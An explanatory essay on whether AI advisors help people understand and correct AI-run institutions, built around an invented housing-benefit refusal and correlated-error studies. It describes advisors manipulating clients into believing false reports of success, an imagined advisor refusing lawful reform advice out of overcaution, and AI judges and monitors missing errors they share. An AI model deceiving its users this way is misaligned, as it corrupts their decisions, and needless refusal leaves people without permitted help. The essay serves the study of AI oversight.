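# AI advisors and human understanding of AI-run systems: remedy for disempowerment or a channel of it

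## What does it mean to understand an AI-run system through an AI?

An AI-run system is an institution or process in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes most of the routine decisions, such as an automated benefits office or a lending desk where software agents approve and refuse loans. People may still write the policy, set the budget and hear occasional appeals, but AI applies the policy to thousands of individual cases. An official who worked through fifty files a week could explain to anyone who asked why the files were being decided as they were. When agents replace the official, the institution loses that source of explanation.

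Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the sudden machine takeover that most writing on AI risk describes. The paper argues that large institutions stay roughly in line with what people want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they cannot drift too far from them. AI that replaces the workers and clerks weakens both influences, even if every AI does the job its owner gave it. The paper supports this argument with mechanisms and historical analogies, such as states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their taxpayers. It does not measure disempowerment, and lists doing so as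 future work.

Loss of comprehension matters because people cannot correct what they do not understand. To change an institution's behaviour, they have to know which decisions are wrong, where they go wrong, and which of the available means could correct them. Without this knowledge, votes, appeals and audits can still exist but achieve very little. Other AI systems might supply this knowledge, though Kulveit and colleagues note that this makes human review depend on "yet more AI-driven cognition".

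An AI advisor is an AI that a person consults to learn what an AI-run system does, why, and what to do about it. It could be a general chatbot or a tool that a council or newspaper buys for the purpose. A person has AI-mediated understanding of a system when their understanding rests on an AI advisor's explanations. Such advisors might restore understanding that people have lost, or they might only shift people's dependence from one AI to another.

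### A refused claim

In this invented example, a city has a group of AI agents run its housing benefit. One agent gathers payroll and bank records, another estimates each household's monthly income, and another applies the city's rules and writes the letter. The income limit is £1,800 a month. A warehouse worker who earns £1,600 a month applies at the start of December. In November her employer also paid her £900 it owed her for work she did in the spring. The estimating agent averages the money she received from September through November and gets £1,900, so the city refuses her. The city's written policy assigns back pay to the months in which a person earned it, so her income is £1,600 and she qualifies, but nobody at the city has noticed the mistake.

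Three people ask an AI advisor about this. The claimant wants to know why the office refused her and what she can do. A councillor on the housing committee has received several similar complaints and wants to know why refusals are rising. A journalist suspects the city is breaking its own rules.

Several steps connect the housing office's system to what these people do, and any of them can fail. The system consists of the agents and the rules they apply. The evidence about it consists of the refusal letter, the written policy, and whatever logs the city releases. If the letter gives no reason beyond "income above the limit", an advisor with only the letter and the policy cannot discover the averaging, though it can still produce a fluent guess. The advisor turns the evidence into an explanation, which is faithful if it states the factors that produced the decision, here the three-month average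 and the back pay. "Your wages went up" would also fit the letter, but it would be false. The person then takes in some or all of the explanation and acts on it, with an appeal, a motion in committee or a newspaper article.

The links can also fail together. Suppose the advisor and the estimating agent run on the same underlying model, and that model treats average deposits as the normal way to work out income. The advisor may then describe the calculation accurately but never flag it as a mistake. This is a shared failure, meaning an error that the system and its advisor, or several advisors, make because of a common cause.

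### Answer, explanation, understanding

Suppose nothing breaks, and the advisor gives the councillor a faithful explanation. She could still be in any of three quite different states.

She might simply know that the office refused this woman because of her back pay. That is useful, and she can pass it on. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses a stock example from philosophy to separate this kind of knowing from understanding. An adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows the cause, but has no idea how faulty wiring starts fires and could not explain it to anyone.

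Or she might be able to repeat an explanation. She tells the committee that the agents average three months of deposits, that £900 of back pay lifted the average to £1,900, and that the limit is £1,800. All of this is true, but when a colleague asks about a tenant on the same wages who got the same back pay in August, she has to go back to the advisor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a similar case, a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that having a correct explanation is not enough, because one must also grasp it. He takes grasp to be largely an ability to recognise things. Someone who grasps what back pay is can pick it out on a bank statement, so a councillor who can repeat the explanation but would miss the back pay there understands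 little.

Understanding, in the full sense, is being able to predict a system's decisions, say what would change them, spot its errors and choose an effective intervention. For the councillor this comes to something quite concrete:

- She can predict that the office will pay the tenant with back pay in August, because August falls outside the three months. She can also predict that it would have paid the warehouse worker if the back pay had been £500, since the average would then be about £1,767.
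- She can say what would change the decision. If the claimant applies again at the start of March, the agents will average December to February, find £1,600 and pay her.
- She can spot errors, including some that nobody complains about. Take a man who earns £2,000 a month and whose employer pays his October wages late, in December. His average for September to November is £1,333, so the office pays him although he is over the limit.
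- She can choose an intervention that works. Raising the limit to £1,900 would help this claimant and leave the flaw in place. A human reviewer who sees only the figure of £1,900 would uphold the refusal. Making the estimating agent assign each payment to the month in which the person earned it would fix the problem in both directions.

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities of roughly this kind. On her view, a person must not only believe correctly that one thing happened because of another, but also have the relationship between the two under control and be able to manipulate it. Robert Nozick made a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). He held that explanation connects a thing to what actually happened, while understanding also places it among the things that could have happened.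 The August tenant is therefore a better test of the councillor's understanding than the claimant she has already heard about.

Hills's abilities concern particular facts, such as why the office refused this claim. The councillor also needs to understand the office as a whole. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) distinguishes understanding that a single sentence can express from understanding a topic or subject matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes the latter to be a grasp of "a fairly comprehensive, coherent body of information". Understanding one decision can be enough for the claimant. The councillor has to see how the estimating agent, the limit and the written policy affect one another, and the journalist needs enough of the same picture to distinguish a rule that the city is breaking from one that is merely harsh.

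Elgin is fairly permissive about how accurate a picture must be to give understanding. She argues that science gives us understanding through models, idealisations and outright distortions, so understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs. Copernicus's theory advanced our understanding of the planets even though it falsely held that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. According to a review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, whether a simplification is true enough depends on the purpose. On this view, an AI advisor can simplify and still give understanding. The councillor does not need the estimating agent's code, and "it averages three months of deposits" may serve her well even if the real calculation has a dozen minor adjustments.

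A simplified picture of the office can be useful, but it doesn't help someone understand a particular refusal if it gives the wrong cause. Duncan Pritchard's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, is a person who believes that an arsonist burned down their house when the cause was faulty wiring. That person doesn't understand why the house burned down. The listener also needs to know that the picture is simplified. Physicists can safely use the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist, because they know it is an idealisation. A scientist who took it for plain fact would have a defective understanding of gases. Similarly, a councillor who hears "it averages three months of deposits" and doesn't know that the adjustments exist will make wrong predictions in the cases where they apply, and she won't know why. An advisor that simplifies therefore also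 has to mark where it has simplified.

Wei stresses that understanding comes in degrees. The standard for it is also higher in some settings than in others. A child's account of why the Earth orbits the sun is good enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. A councillor can reasonably be expected to understand the housing office well enough to do her job, but not as well as its engineers do.

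### Relying on someone else's word

One might object that nobody understands most of what they depend on, and that we manage. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic defence of this position. Epistemic dependence means believing something on another's word because one cannot check the reasons oneself. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence for either, but he thinks such beliefs can be rational. He argues that if A has done the inquiry and has evidence for a claim, and B has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, then B's belief is rational too. This holds even if B could never have done the inquiry and would not understand A's evidence on seeing it. No one has time to think everything through for themselves, and a person who tried would end up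 with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to the right people.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, 

a councillor might reply, but my job is to change the office, and a rational belief about it does not tell me how. The reply has some force. Hardwig defends belief on trust, and a person can borrow a belief far more easily than the ability to work out what happens to the August tenant.

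Hardwig also acknowledges that B's reasons support the belief that A knows the subject but add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If another expert presents contrary evidence, B can answer only with A's word. The councillor who can only repeat an explanation is in this position when the city's press office issues a different one. She could ask another expert whether the advisor is any good, but Hardwig says his own attempts to check experts through other experts only "extended and refined this reliance". A chain of appeals, however long, is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. In the housing case, something in the chain must have examined what the estimating agent did with the £900.

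Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that we depend on experts but disputes Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. If he is right, a councillor who has watched an advisor's earlier explanations hold up may have some evidence of her own, and can collect more. Elgin goes further in her book *Epistemic Ecology*. According to the MIT Press Podcast's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology"* (2026), she holds that thinking for oneself and relying on others reinforce each other, because people learn from their community's shared standards and then help to correct them.

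A councillor who learns about the housing office through an AI may still understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the thing through which we grasp the object. A working fuel gauge is a vehicle through which a driver forms beliefs about the fuel. An advisor's explanation can also be a vehicle, with the housing office as the object. But a driver whose gauge sticks at half full will eventually run out of fuel and learn that it was broken. It is less obvious whether a councillor with a bad advisor would ever find out.

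An AI advisor is a remedy for disempowerment if it passes two tests. First, the people who use it must become able to predict, change, find mistakes in and repair the system's decisions in cases the advisor never discussed with them, though they can keep using the advisor, as drivers keep using the gauge. Second, when the advisor's explanation is wrong, its users must be likely to come across evidence from another source that contradicts it. For example, the councillor might predict which of next month's applicants the office will refuse, then compare her list with the letters that go out.

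If the committee must return to the advisor for every new case, and would feel just as sure of an advisor that was wrong, the city now has two AI systems that its councillors cannot follow. If the advisor tells a claimant to apply again in March, and she does and gets her money, that is a perfectly good result for her, even though she understands almost nothing. The same lack of understanding is a problem for a councillor, who is supposed to be able to change the office.

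## Why do some researchers expect AI advisors to solve the problem, and what do critics answer?

Carl Shulman, who studies what superhuman AI would do to economies and governments, made the fullest case for AI advisors in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He argues that governing is mostly mental work, in which journalists, scientists, civil servants, politicians and voters try to understand what is happening and predict the effects of doing something about it. He expects AI to change such work more than any other kind. He has little doubt that AI will eventually be able to forecast events and assess policies about as well as the evidence allows. He is less sure that people will have such advice when they first need it, or that they will know when to trust it.

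### What good advisors might have done in 2020

Shulman's main example is COVID-19. He suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have slowed early reports to their superiors because a panic could have hurt their careers. In his alternative history, the national leadership has AI that reads the newspapers and the patchy hospital data, and forecasts the harm an uncontained outbreak would do to the country and the ruling party. The local official also has an AI advisor, which tells him what would serve the country as a whole. If he follows the advice and things go badly, he can cite it in his defense, so he has less reason to downplay the outbreak.

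In the next failure, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test for the virus while preventing anyone else from testing. An AI advisor that the president trusted could have told him how the delay would affect the epidemic and his chances of re-election, and that he should overrule the agency.

Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to mass-produce Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much, and that politicians hold back because they fear the embarrassment of buying a useless vaccine more than they value the lives an early one would save. He imagines a public advisor, "HonestGPT", whose estimates everyone can look up, so that a politician who ignores it looks worse when things go wrong. It could also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately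 infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, and predicted what would delay those trials, even a commission going home for the weekend before making a decision.

In Shulman's account, AI advisors supply knowledge and also change who gets the blame, because "the politicians can cite the AI advice". Shifting the blame matters because much of the knowledge already existed. He says the people who best understood vaccine development believed it could go much faster, but they had less influence than they should have had.

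This only works if people believe the advisor. Shulman proposes that rival camps each build their own. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine what a neural network represents internally, to find out what the model represents as true. If the method works, he expects the models to agree, just as scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. A voter who can't check either model can still notice that her opponents' AI gives the same answer as her own side's. He hopes, for example, that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would tell vaccine-sceptical conservatives things about vaccines that they'd never accept from a model built by progressives.

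Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may have no knowable answer, that people often believe what suits them, and that politics is about power as well as facts. Shulman replied that some forecasters reliably do better than others, which means that forecasting takes skill. He said leaders don't need to convince everyone, since they can use AI that their own allies have built or audited. And if even 5% of voters took honest forecasts seriously and switched sides because of them, he argued, politicians would have to care. He conceded that people like news that flatters their side, and that a devout person might ask an AI to protect their faith from awkward facts. He expects AI to make public reasoning either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

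The pandemic example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because we now know which advice was right. A real advisor in January 2020 would have offered probabilities, and some of its confident recommendations would have been wrong. The example is also mostly about better decisions, not better understanding. The official in Wuhan does the right thing because the advisor told him to, and he needn't be able to predict the next outbreak or notice when the advisor has made a mistake. Shulman's proposal gives him and the voter a better reason to trust what they are told, but the official gains very little understanding as the previous section defines it.

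Shulman acknowledges that this reason would be weakest when an advisor's maker has a stake in its advice. Suppose you ask ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and it recommends rules that suit the company. He asks, "can you really trust this?" He thinks the problem becomes fairly easy once AI science is textbook knowledge and every party can train its own model. Before then, one company or country may be well ahead, and it won't want to let rivals inspect its model, because the model is its bargaining power. Even if it did, most voters could do nothing with hundreds of gigabytes of model files. Advisors will therefore be least trustworthy while governments are making their first decisions about AI, which is when Shulman most wants to have them. So he wants people whom the different factions trust to help build and audit the models. The next section discusses how anyone could check an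 advisor.

### People with power will ask

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a narrower argument in 2025, in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. His argument assumes only that powerful people are selfish and ask questions, while Shulman's requires a large part of society to trust its advisors.

He assumes that engineers can make an AI that does what one particular person wants, which people in the thread call single-single alignment. On that assumption, he expects the people who run companies and governments to ask AI what would happen under various arrangements. If the AI predicts that an arrangement would leave humans with no power, they will choose a different one, since they would lose their own power too. Shareholders, board members and ministers don't want this outcome either. If a few organisations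 still drift from their purpose, other people's AI advisors will notice, and courts and governments can intervene.

Greenblatt accepts that organisations may delude many people to gain power, and he worries about power grabs in which a few humans use AI to dominate the rest. But he thinks very powerful people would ask for advice before the organisations they run had deluded them. He therefore concludes only that at least some humans will stay in control.

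Later in 2025 he extended the idea to everyone else. He thought most of the problem would go away if people had aligned AI representatives that helped them use the power they have now. An advisor tells the warehouse worker why the housing office refused her, and a representative might also file the appeal, follow up on it and negotiate with the city's agents.

Some of the critics' objections are about bad advisors, and would disappear if every person had a capable advisor that honestly tried to serve them. Others would remain because they are about competition or who holds power, and no improvement in the advice would answer them.

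### Objections to the advisors

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described bad advisors in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He imagines AI getting steadily better at goals that people can measure, such as profit, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. In the end they achieve nothing, because their advisors manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

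This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an investor pays for clean water in a hundred villages, and her advisor's developers trained it on how satisfied its clients are. Clean water satisfies her, but so does a convincing report about clean water, and the report is cheaper. When she asks whether the project is working, she gets a more convincing report. Greenblatt's argument fails here at the step where the powerful person asks and gets a true answer. He can fairly reply that his argument assumes an aligned advisor and this one isn't aligned with her. In the thread, he treats Christiano's scenario as importantly different from the one in the paper. But the investor can't tell from the conversation which kind of advisor she has.

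Early replies to Christiano's essay predicted that AI would also improve human reasoning, making people better at seeing through this sort of thing. In his interview, Shulman in effect makes the same argument in more detail. AI could easily have both effects at once. For the investor, a lot depends on whether she can learn about the water without relying on her advisors, for instance by sending someone to drink it.

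Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued both sides in the thread. His optimistic argument agrees with Greenblatt that people don't want bad outcomes, so they'll ask what is coming and what they can do. His pessimistic argument proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that does what people want won't make them wiser than they are, because people also want to avoid rocking the boat, questioning their beliefs and thinking too hard. Such an AI could do what its user wants and still leave the user miserable. Developers could teach it to give more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but then the wisdom comes from the developers, and the AI is changing its users' minds by design. For example, if a councillor wants to hear that the housing office is fine, the company that built her AI advisor has to choose whether it leaves her comfortable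 or presses the complaints on her.

Another comment in the thread gives an imagined reply from a helpful, harmless and honest advisor to someone who asks about disempowerment. The advisor politely confirms that society is on a bad path and that only a massive reform of government would avert it. It then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be against the law and its government-aligned overseers are watching, and asks, "do you want some mental health improvement advice instead?" The comment is a joke, but it bears on Greenblatt's argument, which needs an advisor that will say what to do as well as what is wrong. The rules that stop an AI from helping with a coup could also make it reluctant to advise on lawful but drastic reform. How much this matters depends on where developers draw the line, since an advisor could refuse to help plan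 a riot and still help draft a bill.

The thought experiment sets aside all of these difficulties except perhaps Byrnes's, because it isn't clear what "honestly tries to serve them" means for a person whose wishes conflict.

### Two remedies that pull apart

Kulveit and colleagues worry even about AI advisors that work well. They warn that automating the state makes human review depend on more AI and may leave citizens unable to navigate the law without an AI's help. A claimant with an excellent advisor could still be worse off than earlier claimants who could understand the rules themselves.

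The paper's own remedies include AI delegates, which would argue for people's interests and keep pace with the competition that is pushing humans out. The paper also proposes requiring AI systems and their outputs to stay understandable to humans, so that people can still deal with law and institutions on their own. Both remedies are sensible, but each makes the other harder to maintain.

If every claimant has a delegate, nobody needs the refusal letter to be readable. The city can replace it with a data file that delegates parse in a moment, and it can make the rules as intricate as it likes, since only AI will read them. Delegates would also file far more appeals than claimants do now, and the city would probably answer them with more AI. After ten years, claimants might be getting more of the money they are owed, but no councillor could explain how. A strict rule on understandability has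 the opposite drawback. It keeps the system slow and simple enough for people to follow, and a city or company that accepts such limits may lose out to one that doesn't.

One way to keep both would be to treat them as remedies for different people. The claimant mostly needs her money, and a delegate can get it for her. The councillor has to be able to change the office, so its rules and the reasons for its decisions must remain accessible to her, even if no claimant ever reads them. That division lasts only if the city keeps paying for readable records after most people have stopped reading them, which is the sort of expense that budget cuts remove first. The paper proposes both remedies as directions for further work and doesn't specify which should take priority.

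### Objections that good advisors would not answer

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AIs about different ways of running things and avoid the disempowering ones. A defender of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asked who "we" are. In the defender's experience, even prime ministers and chief executives rarely steer their institutions freely. In exchange for status and money, each of them "serves the local god". Much of this exchange is unconscious, so leaders sincerely believe that what helps the institution is best. Such a leader might ask an AI advisor how to make the ministry run better and never think to ask whether it still serves anyone.

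Greenblatt thinks self-interest is enough to prevent this, because people who hold power care about keeping it. The two positions differ over how institutions work today, before AI, so evidence about existing companies and ministries is relevant, and an exchange in the same thread offers a little. A commenter defending the paper admitted to knowing very little about what the companies they held shares in were doing, and guessed that many chief executives don't understand most of what their firms do either. The critic agreed, but pointed out that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway. That is a good point against the idea that control always requires understanding. But on Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies serve people's interests partly because they need human workers and customers, so today's shareholders may have a protection that AI will remove.

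Another commenter who sided with the paper argued that advice is too slow. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, the commenter said, waiting hours or weeks for humans to reach an informed decision would be "organizational suicide", and leaders who insist on waiting will lose their positions to leaders who don't. Greenblatt answered that he never expected people to make every decision themselves with advice. He said that letting a very capable AI that is aligned with you decide for you is even better. He expected only that people would at some point ask for advice about whether they were losing power. He thinks handing decisions to AI is fine, and that what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

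The same critic illustrated the worry about competition with a thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The critic predicts that A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in power.

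Greenblatt broadly accepted the model but questioned several details. He saw no reason why only one team could survive. He also thought B should ask its AI to make the humans in B as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, that AI can compete just as A's does and let the humans decide later how to use the winnings. The only extra cost is keeping the humans alive, and he estimates that feeding everyone on Earth would take about 1% of today's world output. Even in a winner-takes-all contest, B would then have almost an even chance of winning.

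He also worked out what happens if alignment isn't solved. Suppose B starts somewhere between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every point in that range equally likely. B spends a month on safety, and Greenblatt guesses that this gives it a 50% chance of ending up with AI it can trust. To win, B must have started more than a month ahead, and the chance of that is two in six. B's overall chance is therefore

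2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

a third of the 1/2 it would have had with no delay. The inputs are guesses, and Greenblatt uses them to make a point about the kind of loss involved. In his view B pays for safety once, and after that its trustworthy AI helps to keep the next generation trustworthy. He suspects that his opponent expects B to go on paying.

His opponent does say something close to this, arguing that it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI without strong assurance, that assurance will stay extremely expensive, and that those who ship without it will win. Competition affects AI advisors too, because checking an advisor takes time, and under enough pressure people will skip the check.

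Greenblatt defends team B even though its humans, who own the winnings, don't follow what their AI did to get them. He would probably say that they don't need to, since the AI does what they want. That may be right for an investor, but it fits a councillor less well, because she answers to voters for what the housing office does and can't correct a mistake that neither she nor her AI recognises.

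The remaining dispute is about which humans keep power. One commenter imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the rest, and the second employs ten AI workers. Investors put their money in the second, which grows until the first goes bankrupt. Greenblatt said this didn't affect his argument that some humans could keep control and cheaply support everyone else. He added that a typical person shouldn't find this reassuring, and the commenter summed this up as most humans losing control and a few keeping it.

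He proposed AI representatives for everyone as a way to spread power more widely, and critics replied that the representatives would be unequal. One asked whether states and corporations would have them too. The critic imagined an ordinary person with GPT-4, a model from 2023, facing a government that runs tens of thousands of copies of the later and stronger o4, and expected the person's representative to end up convinced of whatever the government wanted. In this scenario the person loses even if every representative is perfectly loyal, because the government has more of them. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, argued in a June 2025 post about this inequality that personal representatives would help a little but would not solve the problem, because states and companies are agents with goals of their own and will have AI as well.

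Another critic turned this into a dilemma about timing. While AI is still fairly weak, people with skill, money and time gain the most from it, so companies and ministries will use it better than the people they deal with. By the time AI is so strong that the user's skill no longer matters, ordinary people will have lost the jobs that gave them bargaining power, and even a superb representative will have nothing to bargain with. Whoever pays for the representatives could also quietly change whose interests they serve.

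The dilemma is strongest where the two sides want opposite things, as when a government wants to keep power that its citizens want back. Many failures of AI-run systems involve no such conflict. Nobody at the city wants the estimating agent to count spring wages as autumn income, and the city loses money when it errs in the other direction. A councillor who already has a vote on the housing committee could get the error fixed with a fairly modest advisor, provided the advisor noticed it.

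## If people cannot check the system, how can they check the advisor?

The councillor has no obvious way to find out whether her advisor would notice the averaging mistake. She turned to an AI because she couldn't follow the housing office's agents, and she can't follow the advisor's workings either. As an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. The councillor cannot check the AI-run system herself.
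2. She should rely on an advisor's account of the system only if she has some check on the advisor.
3. The advisor is as opaque to her as the system.
4. So she cannot check the advisor, and her dependence has only moved from one AI to another.

Adding a second advisor to check the first doesn't help, because people would also need a way to check the second, and any advisor added after it.

The first premise is true of the office as a whole but not of many single decisions. The councillor can reproduce the £1,900 in a minute with the warehouse worker's bank statement and a calculator. She can't do that for thousands of claims, or for claims whose records she never sees. The second premise is hard to deny, but it requires less than it seems to. Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, and those can come from evidence other than the expert's own reasoning.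 People trust a thermometer without knowing how it works because its readings have matched other thermometers and the weather.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which treats two kinds of opacity as one. The councillor can't see inside either AI. But she can ask the advisor as many questions as she likes to which she already knows the answers, whereas the housing office decides real claims and probably won't let her submit invented ones. So the conclusion follows if she has no other source of answers to compare with the advisor's, not merely because she can't see inside either AI. Whether she has such a source varies a lot from one question to the next.

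An advisor can also help a councillor who can't check anything, because an error now has to get past two AIs. It helps less if the two tend to fail together.

### What a second AI catches

Suppose the housing office decides a fraction f of its claims wrongly. A share s of those failures have a cause in common with the advisor, such as an underlying model that treats average deposits as the normal measure of income, and the advisor misses all of them. It misses the remaining failures at a rate m, which is how often it would miss errors if it were fully independent of the office. The fraction of all claims that are wrong without anyone noticing is then

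f × [s + (1 − s) × m].

Take 10,000 claims and set both f and m at 10%, so that the office gets 1,000 claims wrong.

| Share of failures in common (s) | Errors the advisor catches | Errors it misses | Undetected, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 550 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the middle row, halving m to 5% lowers undetected errors only from 5.5% to 5.25%, and an advisor that caught every independent error would still leave 5%. Reducing s from 0.5 to 0.4 does more, lowering them to 4.6%.

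The formula leaves out false alarms. If the advisor also objects to 5% of the 9,000 correct decisions, it raises 450 false alarms, and in the middle row half of its warnings are wrong. The councillor also cannot work out s by counting warnings, because an advisor that rarely objects may be watching an office that makes few mistakes, or it may share nearly all of the office's mistakes. Credit rating agencies badly misjudged a similar quantity before 2008, when their models understated how many mortgages would default together.

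### How alike the errors are

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same errors, mostly on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% of the time on the second, where guessing would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

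Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. Questions that every model gets wrong are also fairly rare. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed 160 of about 12,000 questions, and they all picked the same wrong answer on only one of those.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, which is closer to what an advisor does. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. A city that runs its benefits on a cheap model and has a stronger one from the same company audit it would risk the same inflated rating.

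Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more careful measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions by luck alone, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

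where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

In a second experiment, nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They point out that this is a correlation. A causal test would require making a model less similar to another without also making it worse, and nobody has a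 good way to do that.

Another approach is to ask how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people on each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

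9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more such models could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent voters would have reached.

If the system and its advisor make errors equally often, the correlation between their errors equals s in the formula for undetected failures. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 would leave about 4.5% of the city's claims wrong and undetected, against 1% with an independent advisor. This is only a rough guide, because the judges were wrong on about a third of the items, many of which people also disagree about, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o.

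Agreement between models is sometimes very useful for checking answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and agreement among different models identified correct ones better than a single model acting as checker. The paper attributes this to differences in the models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. One plausible reason for the difference is that a botched calculation can produce any number, while a legal question often has one attractive wrong answer, such as averaging a claimant's deposits.

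### Building the advisor differently

A city can try to lower s by buying its advisor from someone else. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study in which 21 AI judges checked product labels for online shops, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In the housing example, that difference would cut undetected errors from about 5.8% to 4.1%, still well above the 1% that independence would give. Smaller changes seem to do less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In that study, neither a new prompt style nor a new model family removed the shared errors.

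A claimant who seeks a second opinion has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of this is appropriate, because a weak application should fail in most places.

A less accurate advisor may be worth accepting if its failures differ more from the office's. With f at 10%, an advisor that misses 30% of independent errors but shares only a tenth of the office's failures leaves 3.7% undetected, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate advisor in the middle row of the table. A plain computer program that applies the written policy to payroll records might be such an advisor. It would be useless on unusual claims, but it would not treat averaging deposits as normal.

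Whoever builds it, the advisor also needs more evidence than the figure of £1,900.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) also favours Shulman's test, in which political opponents each train an AI and compare the answers. The test protects well against a slant that one builder put in, since rival camps are unlikely to put in the same one, but less well against mistakes that every builder's training produces, because the AIs would agree on those too.

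### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. In an extreme case from mathematics, Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers don't have to follow the 76,000 lines or trust the AI that wrote them, but they do have to trust the checking program and make sure that the statement at the top really is the Riemann Hypothesis.

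The councillor can check some of what the advisor tells her. If it says that the office counted £900 of spring wages as autumn income, she can look at the payslip, the bank statement and the policy. A claim that an error exists usually comes with evidence like this, but she could confirm that there are no other errors only by going through the rest of the files. She would have similar trouble checking the advisor's explanation of why refusals are rising. It might show her five genuine refusals caused by back pay when most of the increase came from a change in how the agents treat overtime. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, is an attempt to make more questions checkable in the way the wages error is.

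### Advisors with a track record

People can test an advisor by checking its forecasts against what happens, without understanding how the advisor works. In its explanation of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, Epoch AI points out that a model can't have seen the answers in training if the events haven't happened yet.

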